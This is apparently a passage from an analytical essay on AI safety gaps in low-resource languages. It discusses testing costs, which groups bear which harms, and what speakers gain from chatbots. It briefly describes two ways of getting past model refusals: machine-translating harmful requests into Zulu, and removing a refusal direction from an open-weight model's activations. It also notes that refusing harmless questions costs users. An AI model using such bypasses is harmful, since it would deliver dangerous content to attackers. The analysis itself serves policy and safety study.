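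Weaker protection most directly benefits a company by saving it money on safety work, but the evidence for this is indirect. Developers may run safety tests they don't publish, and no company has disclosed a decision to skip a language to save money. The possible saving can be estimated from the translation costs calculated earlier. Translating 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests would cost about $3,200 to $22,000 per language, or $64,000 to $440,000 for twenty languages. Checking the replies and repairing the model would cost more. Even so, $440,000 is about what 100,000 Go subscribers pay in a month.

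The small saving weakens the argument that developers profit much from leaving these languages untested. It also weakens their excuse, because a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford the tests. But a start-up with one product and little money could be keeping its price down in large part by choosing a small model and skipping a Khmer safety test, and it may pass some of that saving on to its customers.

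### Who bears the cost of each failure

| Failure | Who usually bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing medical or legal advice | The person who asked, and perhaps their family |
| Refusal of a harmless question | The person who asked |
| A threat, scam or piece of propaganda in a local language | Mostly other speakers of that language |
| Dangerous instructions that an attacker obtains through translation | Whomever the attacker targets, anywhere |

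When a model gives bad advice in a low-resource language, the harm falls on people who speak that language. If it tells a parent in Hausa to wait at home with a child who needs a hospital, the child and family suffer the consequences. The same weakness poses little risk to English speakers, and the company behind the model may never hear what happened.

Weak refusal is different, because an attacker does not need to know the language. Somebody in London could machine-translate a request into Zulu, as Yong, Menghini and Bach did with GPT-4, and translate the reply back into English. Zulu speakers have not caused this harm, and they may not suffer it either, since the victim might also be in London.

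This complicates the charge of cost-shifting, which requires that harms fall on particular disadvantaged groups. A weakness that anyone can exploit against anyone spreads the harm much more widely, and may even move some of it from speakers of low-resource languages to people in richer countries, who are attractive targets for fraud.

One reason to think that speakers of low-resource languages still bear a disproportionate share of the harm is that attackers often have other options. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can weaken its refusals, as Wang's team did by removing a single direction from the model's activations, so poor refusal in Khmer adds little to what a skilled attacker can already do. But a Khmer speaker who asks the same model about an overdose has no alternative and gets the unprotected answer.

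The other reason is that companies have more incentive to fix failures that threaten everyone. If people can get weapon instructions from a model by translating their request into Zulu, governments and the company's customers will demand a fix. Bad advice about malaria in Hausa creates less pressure because its victims are fewer and poorer, and their complaints are less likely to reach the company. Over time, a developer could fix the failures that outsiders can exploit and leave those that harm only the language's speakers. No study has tracked which failures developers fix first, so this remains a prediction. The two kinds of fixes also overlap, since training a model to refuse weapons requests in Zulu would protect Zulu speakers too.

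Scams and threats are an intermediate case. A criminal who wants to deceive people in northern Nigeria needs fluent Hausa, and a chatbot can provide it if it writes Hausa well but rarely refuses to write scams or threats. The criminal may live abroad, but the victims are mostly Hausa speakers.

Some harms come from good performance rather than weak protection. Okolo and Tano describe police in Hungary and Romania misusing Romani translations to target young Romani people. A translation tool that refused every dangerous request in Romani would still have helped the police read private messages. Speakers of a small language lose some privacy when outsiders can use software to translate it, and a refusal test cannot detect that loss.

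### What speakers get in return

Speakers of low-resource languages also gain a lot from these models, and for many of them an imperfect chatbot is probably much more useful than none. Millions of Indians got a free year of ChatGPT Go, and people with few doctors or lawyers nearby can ask medical or legal questions they would otherwise have no one to ask. A user who pays nothing and sees no advertisements contributes only data, and if the company trains on that data, some of the benefit may return to the user through a better model.

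For Heeks, such benefits do not rule out adverse incorporation, which depends on how the two sides share the value and what the weaker side could otherwise have had. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot brings a Yoruba speaker $20 a year in useful advice and saved time, exposes her to bad answers with an expected cost of $2, and earns the company $1. She is $18 better off, far more than the company earns.

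Suppose that spending five cents per user on testing and repair would have halved her expected losses. By not spending it, the company saved five cents and she missed out on a dollar. Under Heeks's 2022 wording, that dollar counts as a loss even though she is still much better off with the chatbot than without it. But it is hard to call the company's share of the value disproportionate when it earned $1 and saved five cents. The result would change if her advice were worth only $3, or if the company raised its price after she had come to depend on it. Researchers have measured some of the token costs and error rates needed for this calculation, but not what the advice is worth to her or what her data is worth to the company.
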